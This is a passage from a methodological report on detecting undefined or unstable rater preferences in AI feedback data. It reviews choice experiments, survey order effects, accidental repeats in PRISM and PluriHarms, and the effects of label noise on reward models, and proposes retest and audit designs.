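Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs about what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake *normative assumptions*. No amount of observation can supply them. A detector for undefined preferences needs at least two, and the working definition already relies on both. The first is that some influences, such as the order of the replies, are irrelevant to what a person wants. The second is that people with a preference usually act on it.

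The detector also needs assumptions about how common mistakes are, whether one answer affects the next, how long a view should last, and how stable it has to be to count as settled. Developers can partly test some of these, for example by checking the order of a person's answers or by comparing short gaps between answers with long ones. Developers have to choose the threshold for a settled view, and they should report how the results change when they move it.

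## Collecting answers that can show the difference

Most feedback datasets hold one answer per rater per question, which is too little to show whether Daniel has a view about the two care-home replies. A developer who wants to find out has to ask him again after changing something. It also helps to let him say that he has no view, and to record how long he took and how sure he felt.

### Asking again

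A study would normally start by repeating some questions after a delay to see whether the answers depend on passing circumstances such as mood or tiredness. This requires a second session, and some people won't come back for it.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries. One lottery was clearly better in six of the choices, but four had no obvious winner, such as an even chance of $0.50 or $4.50 against a lottery that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. When each choice came up three times, with other questions in between, 90% of the students changed at least one answer, almost always on one of those four.

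Closeness in value did not explain which choices were hard. In one easy pair, the lotteries' average payoffs differed by only 2.5 cents, but one lottery never paid less than the other, and 6% of students wavered. In a hard pair whose average payoffs differed by about 36 cents, 48% wavered.

Most of the students also changed answers when they knew a question was being repeated back to back, and 79% said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge. So it is better to space repeats apart and not mention them. Even then, repeating a question won't reveal any influence that is the same both times, such as a fixed order.

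Rewording a question reveals people who answer from a cue in it, like those who guessed what the Monetary Control Act did from its name. But it is hard to write two versions with the same meaning. Ruth might answer the similar questions "Which reply is better?" and "Which reply would you rather receive?" differently, because she thinks most people need direct advice but wants the careful reply for herself. A developer can have a separate group judge whether the wordings are equivalent, but this requires another small study.

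Swapping the order of the options is the easiest change, and one answer per person is enough to measure its effect on a group. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, surveyed 11,114 Americans who had signed up for online polls. When the first answer on the list was that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally, 43% chose it, compared with 34% when it was second. But a swap doesn't detect people who answer at random, because they pick each option equally often in either order. A group average can also hide order effects, because people who favor the first option can cancel out people who favor the last.

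A study can also change how people answer, for example by having them score each reply out of 100 as well as choose between replies. Suppose a rater picks A over B but scores A at 60 and B at 70. The developer can then offer her a choice between A and a third reply, C, that she scored at 65. If she picks A again, her choices are consistent with each other and the error is probably in her scores. This method takes at least three extra answers per pair, and often shows only that the rater doesn't know what the scores mean.

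Finally, a developer can test one underlying value with several questions, such as eight pairs of replies on different topics, each pairing a direct reply with a cautious one. If Ruth picks the direct reply seven times, she probably has a general preference for directness. If Daniel picks it four times, he may have no view, or he may want directness about money and caution about family. Asking him the same eight questions again would help distinguish these possibilities, because if his preference depends on the topic, he should give the same answers.

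### Letting people show that they have no view

All of these methods infer a missing preference from inconsistency. A more direct approach is to add an option for people who can't rank the alternatives and give them a reason to use it honestly.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had 639 people compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. In half of the comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the rankings, leaving out the "don't know" answers, and could then pay the person with whichever gamble in a new pair the estimate favored. This gave people a reason to rank only the pairs they had a view on.

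Overall, 39% of participants used the option at least once, but they used it in only about 3% of comparisons. In a more complex and ambiguous version of the task, 76% used it. More information about the gambles would probably not have reduced its use much. People who were sure how likely a verb was used the option almost as often as people who weren't (36% and 43%), and stating the odds did not change the share who used it.

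The same people also compared the same pairs without the option, and 95% contradicted at least one preference they had stated with it. Nielsen and Rigotti treat this as incompleteness that people did not report. But even if every preference were complete, a 3% chance of a slip on each answer would make about 95% of people contradict themselves at least once over 50 comparisons. Better evidence of incompleteness is that reversals were most common on the pairs that other people had marked "don't know". An explicit option therefore seems to identify some of the questions on which preferences are incomplete, but to miss many of the people who waver on them.

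People need a stronger reason to pay to postpone a choice than to tick a box saying they would. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) recruited people for two sessions a week apart. Participants could commit to a sure gain, commit to a lottery, or keep both open and decide at the second session. Committing early earned a small bonus, which Danan explains was meant to rule out indifference. Mei would take the bonus, since she doesn't mind which option she gets. Someone who gives it up to wait wants something from the delay.

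In an earlier version, *Are preferences incomplete?*, two-thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the theory showed some indecision. The average was about 17% on a scale where 0 means a person can rank every pair. But people may also wait because they have a preference today and expect a different one next week, or because they hope to learn something in the meantime.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested whether the chance to defer makes the remaining choices more consistent. They asked 282 people to choose from 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose every time, while the other could defer at a possible cost of £1 or 50p. About a third of the second group deferred at least once. Of the people who could defer, 71% made fully consistent choices, compared with 57% of those who had to choose.

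Part of that gap is an artifact, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. On a measure that allows for this, the gap falls from 14 percentage points to about 4. The option may still matter a good deal to some people. Among those who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire, 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they couldn't. Among decisive people, the figures were 72% and 70%. (These are raw figures too, but fewer choices are less likely to account for a gap of 31 points.)

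Deferral also produced false alarms. In the first of the two experiments, the researchers excluded 58 people who deferred on menus with only one headset, where they had nothing to compare. Some may have wanted to try the headset on before deciding, which the experiment allowed.

Another way to avoid choosing is to let chance decide. Agranov and Ortoleva offered their students a computerized coin flip for 5 cents, and 29% took it at least once, mostly on hard choices. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered a free randomizer in a series of 21 choices. Participants could draw from an urn with a known mix of red and black balls or from one with an unknown mix, and they won €15 if they drew their own color. The known urn held 100 red balls in the first choice, and each later choice had five fewer red balls and five more black ones.

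A person who thinks that half the balls in the unknown urn are red should be indifferent at only one point in the series, when the known urn is also half red. About half of the participants chose the randomizer more than once. Hardly anyone did so when the alternative was a sure payment rather than the unknown urn, so carelessness is not a good explanation.

Hedging is a better alternative explanation for mixing. A person who dislikes the unknown urn's uncertainty may mix to spread the risk, even if their preferences are complete. The 2019 version of Cettolin and Riedl's paper, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate hedging from incomplete preferences. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of the people who had mixed repeatedly would never pay a small amount to do so, which fits having no ranking. About a third would always pay, which fits a taste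 for randomizing.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out in *Difficult Decisions* that this reading depends on an assumption about what people with complete preferences would pay. They had people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and found that even very general theories of complete preferences could not explain all of the mixing. But everyone in their experiment wanted to bet on the larger shape, and could have found out which one that was with a ruler. Likewise, opening the urn would have settled the choices in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment. For a developer, such cases are closer to an unknown preference than to Daniel's case, because the person would know what to choose if they learned the missing fact.

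Offering people a free randomizer probably counts too many preferences as undefined. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) found that most people randomized in most questions, over very wide ranges of value. It seems unlikely that people lack a preference in most simple choices about money, especially when Nielsen and Rigotti's participants reported lacking one in only 3% of choices. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, attributes most randomizing to noisy choice and only a small share to incomplete preferences.

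Researchers can add the small-improvement test to any of these methods, as Danan and Ziegelmeyer did with their bonus. It is harder to apply to chatbot replies. Adding a helpline number to the direct reply about care homes improves it, but also makes it more careful, which changes the trade-off Daniel was stuck on. Paying raters a few cents to pick one reply doesn't solve this, because even Ruth might take the money when she doesn't have to live with the advice. Fixing a clumsy sentence in the reply is a safer improvement, if raters notice the change.

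### Confidence, speed and strength

The simplest evidence to collect along with an answer is the person's stated confidence in it. In work published in 2023, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people to value a lottery and then say, in percent, how sure they were that its true value to them was close to their answer. Enke and Graeber call people's doubt about their answers *cognitive uncertainty*, and used it to help explain why valuations respond too little to changes in the odds.

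A confidence question takes one extra click, but it assumes there is a true value to be sure about. Katherine might report 40% confidence because she has a preference she can't identify, or because she has none. Halevy and colleagues add that nothing rewards an accurate answer. People can also be overconfident, as the students who reversed their preferences between bets were.

Response time is free to collect, and people find it harder to fake. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants took longest when they reported that they could not rank two gambles. To see why a slow answer can also mean a close call, consider the *drift diffusion model*, which Agranov and Ortoleva describe. A person gathers noisy impressions of two options until they add up to enough for a decision:

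X(t) = X(t − 1) + d + ε(t)

X(t) is the running total after t steps, and starts at zero. The pull d is larger the more the person prefers A, and ε(t) is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The person answers A when the total reaches a limit b, and B when it reaches −b. With b set at 10, the standard approximation gives these results:

| Pull toward A (d) | Average steps to answer | Chance of choosing A |
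|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong preference) | 20 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 (mild preference) | 76 | 88% |
| 0 (no pull either way) | 100 | 50% |

By the working definition, the person in the middle row has a settled preference, as long as wording and order don't matter, but takes almost as long as someone with no pull either way. When there is no pull, individual times typically vary by about 80 steps around the average, so one slow answer says very little. Mei would be slow as well. In Gerasimou's experiment with gift cards, people took 7.6 seconds on average when they chose both of two options, which was how they could show indifference, and 5.8 seconds when they chose one. (Some of the difference may be the time it takes to tick a second box.)

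A fast answer doesn't guarantee a settled preference either. If Daniel gets a head start toward whichever option he reads first, he will reach that limit quickly and pick that option, whether it is A or B.

Response times are more useful when one person answers the same question many times. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer's method counts the A and B answers given within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If A leads at every cutoff, A is better on average for that person, assuming that larger differences produce faster answers. When someone usually chooses A but likes B more on average, A doesn't lead at every cutoff, because the B answers come faster. Few raters will answer one question often enough to use this method.

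Survey researchers also measure *attitude strength*: how important an issue is to someone, how certain they feel and how much they know. Importance alone is a poor guide because people can care a great deal about an issue and still be torn, like those whose answers shifted with question order. It is therefore worth asking raters about importance and mixed feelings separately, and about the two replies they are comparing rather than the topic in general.

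### Inattention, fraud, fatigue and memory

Survey respondents who aren't trying can look just like respondents without a view. Mercer's study compared three ways of removing *bogus respondents*, who make no effort to answer truthfully and only want the reward. The first used trap questions, to which the true answer is almost certainly no. 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, an invented social network. 18% answered yes to at least one of the four trap questions.

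| Screening method | Share removed | Average order effect across 13 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 3 points |
| Automated checks before the survey | 48% | 4 points |
| Matching names to voter records | 64% | 9 points |

Matching made the order effect worse because many honest people refused to give their name and address, while some bogus respondents supplied details that matched. Trap questions did best and removed the fewest people. But they can't remove non-attitudes, because they only test whether someone is reading and telling the truth. Daniel would pass every trap, since he knows he hasn't been to space, and then choose whichever reply came first.

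The remaining 3 points could come from undetected bogus respondents, from people like Daniel, or from both. The 3 points also leave out anyone who answers at random without regard to order.

Using inconsistency as an attention check is especially risky. Dropping raters who change their answers to repeated questions removes many of the undefined preferences the study is meant to find and makes the population's preferences look more settled than they are. It is safer to use checks with a known right answer, such as a pair in which one reply is plainly wrong, and to report the results with and without the people who fail.

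Some fraud makes answers more consistent. A rater who pastes both replies into a chatbot and copies its choice may give the same answer in every session, but the preference is not the rater's. Mercer found that about 1% of written answers had probably come from AI, and notes that subtler cases may have gone undetected.

Fatigue makes late answers noisier, so each person should get the questions in a different random order. If agreement is lower for questions that came late in a session, fatigue is a likely cause. Memory makes repeated answers more consistent, and its effect is harder to remove. Longer gaps between repeats and plenty of other questions help, and the developer can ask at the end which questions people recognized. If agreement is much higher on those questions, some of the apparent stability may come from people remembering their earlier answers.

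### A design for 200 people and 50 questions

Suppose a developer wants to know how often raters lack a settled preference between chatbot replies. With 50 questions, the developer could use 40 to cover five trade-offs, such as directness against caution, with eight pairs of replies for each. The other ten would be checks. Four would include a plainly worse reply, three would offer two nearly identical replies, and three would have raters choose between positions on an invented law.

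Everyone answers all 50 questions once. The developer then picks 20 to repeat: the two most evenly split pairs from each trade-off, one more from each at random, and five of the checks. The random pairs are included because some people may have no view even when the overall result is lopsided. Each of the 20 needs four answers per person, since two or three can't separate people who have no view from people who have one but sometimes choose the wrong answer by mistake.

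| Session | Day | Answers per person | Answers from 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all 50 questions | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 2: the 20 repeated questions | 14 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 3: the same 20 | 28 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 4: the same 20, then small improvements | 42 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Total | | 120 | 24,000 |

At a minute per answer, this takes 400 hours of raters' time, compared with about 670 for asking all 50 questions four times. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) used fewer questions and more repeats, showing 308 people 15 menus five times each, for about 23,000 choices. The two-week gap between sessions is a compromise, because raters are more likely to remember their answers after a shorter gap and to have really changed their minds after a longer one. If a tenth of the raters drop out before each new session, the developer has to recruit about 275 to finish with 200.

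Each person should see each repeated question four times, once for each combination of the two wordings and two orders, in a random sequence. After every choice, they answer a second question about whether they clearly prefer that reply, slightly prefer it, find the two equally good, see merit in both but can't rank them, or have no view. This way everyone makes a choice, but people can still report that they had nothing to base it on.

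In the last session, the developer picks five questions for each person, starting with those on which the person's answers have changed and choosing any others at random. For each question, the person compares an improved A with the original B, and then the original A with an improved B. Indifferent people should mostly pick the improved reply both times.

Questions with a plainly worse reply give a rough estimate of how often people make mistakes. If only 2% of answers to those questions are wrong, an 11% error rate is a less convincing explanation for inconsistency on other questions, although people may make more mistakes on harder ones. The order of the options helps to identify people like Daniel, who will pick the first reply in all four sessions. Someone choosing by coin toss would do that one time in 16. If 80 of the 200 people were tossing coins on some question, about five would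 match his pattern by chance, so 25 matches would point to a real effect of order.

Four answers are still too few to classify one person on one question. Someone with a 60% chance of picking A each time will pick it four times in a row in 13% of cases and look settled. To estimate that chance separately for each combination of wording and order, the developer would need 16 answers to the same question, even at only four per combination, and by then many raters would remember their earlier answers.

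## Checking feedback data already collected for AI training

Most developers already have a large set of ratings and no easy way to question the raters again. But some of these datasets contain accidental repeats, because one person happened to judge the same exchange twice, or judged two prompts that ask for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose notation for a missing preference appeared earlier, searched two public datasets for such cases. (They first posted the paper as *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*.)

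They sort answers into four types. *Non-attitudes* and *constructed preferences*, both familiar from surveys and choice experiments, would count as undefined under the working definition. A *measurement artifact* occurs when the task fails, as when a rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the reply. It is no evidence of whether the rater's preference is defined, because the rater may have a firm view that the answer didn't record. A *genuine preference* is a real view, though it may not be fully formed.

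### Accidental repeats in two datasets

In the first dataset, PRISM, people from many countries talked with chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score changes.

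| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs with scores at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56% | 37% |

These rates probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different replies, as they had been asked to do.

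The 56% figure may have the same problem. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, explain that up to four models answered the opening prompt of each PRISM conversation, and that one person's scores for those answers typically spanned 52 points. In a robustness check with the same similarity cutoff, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. PRISM has about 8,000 conversations with three or four opening replies each, enough for roughly 40,000 pairs of different replies to the same prompt. The larger set therefore probably consists mostly of such pairs, and the median rater's 56% is suspiciously close to the 55% for that set.

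The PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent in meaning, but in the other four they thought one prompt was more harmful. By their coding, the rater correctly gave the more harmful prompt a higher score in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases. A stricter count includes only differences of more than 30 points on the equivalent pairs and more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the others. That leaves 78 of 673 cases, or 12%.

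Even the equivalence of the prompts is open to dispute. One asks how to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and another asks how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0, and the average score was 15 points lower for the second. A rater who knows little about reactors might take the second prompt for a question about efficiency. In that case, the wording changed how the rater understood the request, and the rater could still have a settled view of sabotage.

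### Forty-four cases sorted by hand

The best evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

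For example, one person scored a correct answer about burying a geocache 89 and then 15, which the paper called a non-attitude. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, which the paper called a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. A reply that only repeated the user's words received 47 and 1, so the rater probably failed to read it properly the first or second time.

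These 44 cases can't show how common each type is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The researchers also based the labels partly on content, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that kind of exchange. This partly explains why they labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks.

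Other explanations fit some of the cases. The person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have thought it was fine each time but not known what score to give it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are interpretations, and that an extreme non-attitude can look just like a very unstable constructed preference. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the labels. They suggest that developers who must collect ratings of greetings ask whether a greeting is acceptable instead of asking for a score out of 100.

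### Who counts as an inconsistent rater

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters reverses 18.6% of majority verdicts about whether a prompt is harmful. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which involves no repeated questions:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within one theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

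The themes are kinds of harm, such as self-harm or privacy. A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as their scores in general. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. They found that raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than raters above it. They also simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn from the more consistent half.

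But a careful rater can have a high ratio. Suppose she scores five prompts about self-harm 10, 20, 50, 90 and 100, because some ask how to get help and others ask for methods. She might give the same scores next month. Another rater who noticed only the topic might score all five 95 and have a ratio of zero.

Raters who score near the top of the scale may also look consistent because their scores have less room to vary. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts in a theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict rater sees the same differences between the prompts but wants to score each one 30 points higher. The scale stops at 100, so her scores are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance is 200 for the lenient rater and 64 for the strict one, although they distinguish the prompts equally well.

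Dividing by each rater's overall variance corrects for this only if the ceiling compresses all of that rater's scores equally. PluriHarms also includes harmless prompts, and scores near 0 on those keep a strict rater's overall variance high. The ceiling could therefore produce some of the correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and a rater's average harm score. Researchers could estimate how much by simulating raters whose judgments are equally variable and cutting off their scores at 0 and 100.

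The 18.6% figure also needs a comparison with removing raters at random. Some prompts have average scores near 50, so removing any half of the raters can change their verdicts. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. They don't report how many would change with a random half.

They found no separate groups of good and bad raters. The ratio varied smoothly from person to person, so the median is an arbitrary place to divide the raters. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. Themes accounted for more than four times as much variation as raters did, though this may be partly because some themes contain more varied prompts.

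Ghafouri and colleagues consider whether inattention could explain their results. They report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it depends on content and wording. The inconsistent raters therefore probably read at least some of the material, but their attention could still have lapsed on a dull exchange of thanks.

Another objection is that better noise models could handle the problem, for example by giving each rater a separate error rate. The paper's first reply is that the four types need different remedies. This is convincing, because a developer can't tell from an error rate whether to rewrite a question or stop asking it. The second reply, that the inconsistency leans toward permissive judgments, is weaker, because a model could estimate each rater's leniency as well as their error rate.

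### Changing answers about kidneys

Accidental repeats are rare, so other researchers have planned them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) expands on the earlier research into who should get a scarce kidney, research that had fewer than 50 participants. It reports on 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices between two hypothetical patients, described by features such as time on the waiting list, years of life to be gained and number of dependent children. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled.

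People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight features.

Even if participants depart from their own most common answer only 20% of the time on average, many of them may have no preference. Each person answered each repeated choice between six and ten times. Someone tossing a coin would depart from whichever answer turned out to be more common about 36% of the time on average. An average of 20% could therefore mean that everyone slips about one time in five, or that just over half of the participants toss coins and the rest never change their answers. With this many answers per person, looking at how the departures are spread across people would help distinguish the two.

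Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked whether the models made the same predictions. They then split participants at the median on each kind of stability.

| | Fitted models stable | Fitted models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Repeated answers changed | 55 people | 153 people |

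A median split puts roughly half of the participants in the unstable group, no matter how stable they are. The two measures also overlap, because random answers make the fitted models change even if a person's priorities don't. The 55 people with stable models but changing answers are perhaps the most interesting. They may have steady priorities that rank the two patients almost equally. Since the patients are described in numbers, a researcher could check for indifference by giving one patient an extra year of life.

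Unstable people were also harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but this model made more errors than the individual models for every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that varies at random. A high error rate, like a prediction of 50%, could therefore mean either that the preference is undefined or that the model hasn't learned it.

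People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system should follow their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and started skipping details, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why people changed, and that researchers also need to ask for reasons. But people can be wrong about their reasons, as the experiment with identical stockings showed.

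### Swapped choices

Wu repeated the card trick with chatbot replies in place of photographs of faces. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to point out the switch in 182 of the 200 cases (91%).

This is not an error rate for feedback data, because ordinary platforms don't swap replies and they record a rater's choice before asking about it. As with the photographs, even a participant with a firm preference may miss a swap because she forgot her choice or trusted the page. The written explanations help separate some of these possibilities.

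| What the explanation matched | Share of swaps | What could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| The participant pointed out the switch | 9% | Remembered the choice and said so |
| The reply they had chosen | 34.5% | Remembered it, but did not read or question the page |
| The reply they had rejected | 21% | Forgot, trusted the page, or had no settled preference |
| Neither reply in particular | 35.5% | Any of these |

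In the second row, participants defended their original choice without objecting to the page, so their silence is weak evidence about whether they had a preference. Some people also noticed more than they reported at the time. Nine participants reported none of the four swaps, but described the manipulation when asked about it in a questionnaire afterwards.

Missing preferences are most likely in the third row. One participant had chosen a reply about how Lucifer became linked with Venus, then praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. Even this may only show that people can find something to praise in whatever text they are shown. Showing the same pair again later, with no label, would be more informative. Someone who had merely forgotten would tend to choose the original reply again, while someone without a view could choose either. Because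 a swap can change a preference, the researcher would also need to retest some unswapped pairs. Wu leaves retesting to future work.

### How reward models respond to bad labels

To test how unreliable labels affect training, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a public set of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. For a small model, reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. For a larger model, it took about 33%. Accuracy was much less sensitive to the reversals. The smaller model ranked 0.9 percentage points fewer test pairs correctly with 10% of labels reversed, and 4.5 points fewer with 30% reversed.

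A coin toss gives the wrong label half the time, so if a share u of labels are coin tosses, the effect is like reversing u/2 of them. By that calculation, the small model's score difference would halve when about a third of the labels were coin tosses, and the larger model's would halve at about two-thirds.

A smaller difference can be appropriate when labels are less reliable, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into a less confident prediction. But a developer who monitors only accuracy won't notice how many labels carry no information. In the extreme case, Wu reversed half of the labels and used the resulting reward model to choose the best of up to 64 replies. Its choices were no better than random, but the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

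Which labels are wrong also matters. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the most widely separated scores left it largely intact. People probably lack a preference most often on close pairs. But if they labeled those pairs at random, they would do less damage than this experiment suggests, because only about half of the labels would be reversed.

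### Disagreement and stated priorities

Many datasets have no repeats but have several raters for each pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two such datasets in *Diverging Preferences*. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and identified ten causes, which they grouped into unclear requests, style, refusals and errors. Length was the most common cause, playing a part in 38% of the disagreements they coded in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies are 356 and 53 words long. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes.

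They are probably right that much of it isn't careless error. But they compared different people's answers, not one person's answers on two occasions, and inferred the causes from the texts. People with firm tastes could disagree over a difference in length, and so could people like Daniel. The replies would look the same in both cases.

Reward models trained in the standard way don't help find these pairs. When Zhang and colleagues treated a small difference in scores as a sign of disagreement, the models did slightly worse than guessing.

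Another possible sign is a mismatch between what people say they want and what they reward. In PRISM, participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and safety, before they scored any replies. Chen and colleagues found that, of the text features they measured, length had the strongest influence on scores, although the survey had not mentioned it. Replies one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher. Participants' stated priorities did not, on average, predict how they responded to text features meant to represent the seven qualities, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety.

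Much of this mismatch disappeared with a better measure, so it may not mean that people don't know what they want. People who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that *other participants* had perceived as strong on it. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length. When someone's stated and revealed preferences conflict, a developer should therefore check how well the text features capture the qualities before deciding that the preference is undefined.

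### Raters under strain

Working conditions might push many raters' answers in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods reading distressing material may come to favor replies that offer immediate comfort. They have no direct evidence of this in people who compare chatbot replies, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation.

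If strain does affect raters' choices, collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't remove the effect. If a share f of answers comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall share choosing that reply rises by f × δ. For example, if 20% of answers come from strained raters and δ is 15 percentage points, a 50% result becomes 53%.

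Repeating the question may not reveal the effect either if the strain is the same in every session. A developer can look for indirect signs, such as choices that drift during long sessions or after a run of distressing prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if no drift remained after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions.

### An audit with few or no repeats

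A developer who has to work with existing data could proceed as follows:

1. Find out what the dataset records. The most useful items are rater IDs, times, the order of the replies, the exact instructions, and any ties or comments.
2. Find every case where one rater judged exactly the same prompt and replies more than once. Count the consistent cases as well as the inconsistent ones, and set aside duplicates that appeared on the same screen.
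3. Measure order effects. If the platform randomized the order and raters chose the first reply 56% of the time, then at least 12% of answers depended on position (2 × 0.56 − 1). Repeat the calculation for each topic and for each rater with several hundred answers.
4. Split each rater's answers into two random halves, and estimate from each half how much the rater favors qualities such as length. Chen and colleagues used this approach to find lasting differences between people, although a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate any one person's tastes well.
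5. Look for changes within sessions, after distressing prompts, and around the dates when instructions changed. Compare similar topics, so that a change in the questions doesn't look like a change in the raters.
6. Where several people judged the same pair, have coders describe how the replies differ without seeing the ratings. Use the descriptions to choose pairs for a retest.
7. Test any filter for inconsistent raters against the removal of equally many raters at random, and check whether the ends of the scale could explain who passes.
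8. If some raters are still available, ask them a few questions again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

Twenty repeats are enough to spot someone who answers almost everything at random. But if a rater agrees with their earlier answers on 80% of those repeats, that rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. It also doesn't show which of the rater's other answers to trust.

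If the dataset has no repeats and the raters can't be asked again, the audit can't establish whether Ruth or Daniel has a view about a particular pair of replies. An order effect shows that some answers depended on which reply came first, but not which raters gave those answers, and random answers produce no order effect. Even a rater who consistently prefers long replies may have no view about some pairs in which one reply is longer.

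The audit can also miss differences in how raters understand the question. One rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "kind" could both pass every check while answering different questions. The developer would have to ask raters what they thought the word meant.

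## Training a model to predict which preferences are undefined

Retests and audits cover only the people and questions that a developer goes back to. To cover the rest, the developer trains a detector on people who answered repeatedly, then uses it to estimate how likely a preference is to be undefined for someone who has answered once or not at all.

The model estimates u(i, q), the probability that person i has an undefined preference on question q, given the available data about both. For the care-home replies, a good model would give Ruth a low value and Daniel a high one, although both picked A. Its inputs might include the text of the replies, the person's answers to other questions and how long the person took to reply. No dataset records u, so the developer has to train the model on signs that a preference is undefined.

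### Labels and their biases

| Training label | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer on a retest | People who slipped, learned something or are indifferent | People who repeat an answer by luck, from memory or because the layout never changes |
| Changed answer after rewording | People who rightly took the two wordings to mean different things | People who respond to a cue that both wordings share |
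| Deferral | People who want more information or don't want to be responsible | People who find it quicker to pick something |
| "No view" answer | People who are in a hurry or keeping their view private | People like Daniel, who feel sure each time |

Retest labels are also noisy. In the earlier example, where 60% of people have firm views and 40% toss coins, coin-tossers make up a quarter of the people whose two answers match. A model that learns to treat every match as a settled preference will therefore underestimate how many preferences are undefined. With four answers per person, coin-tossers make up only about 8% of those whose answers all match.

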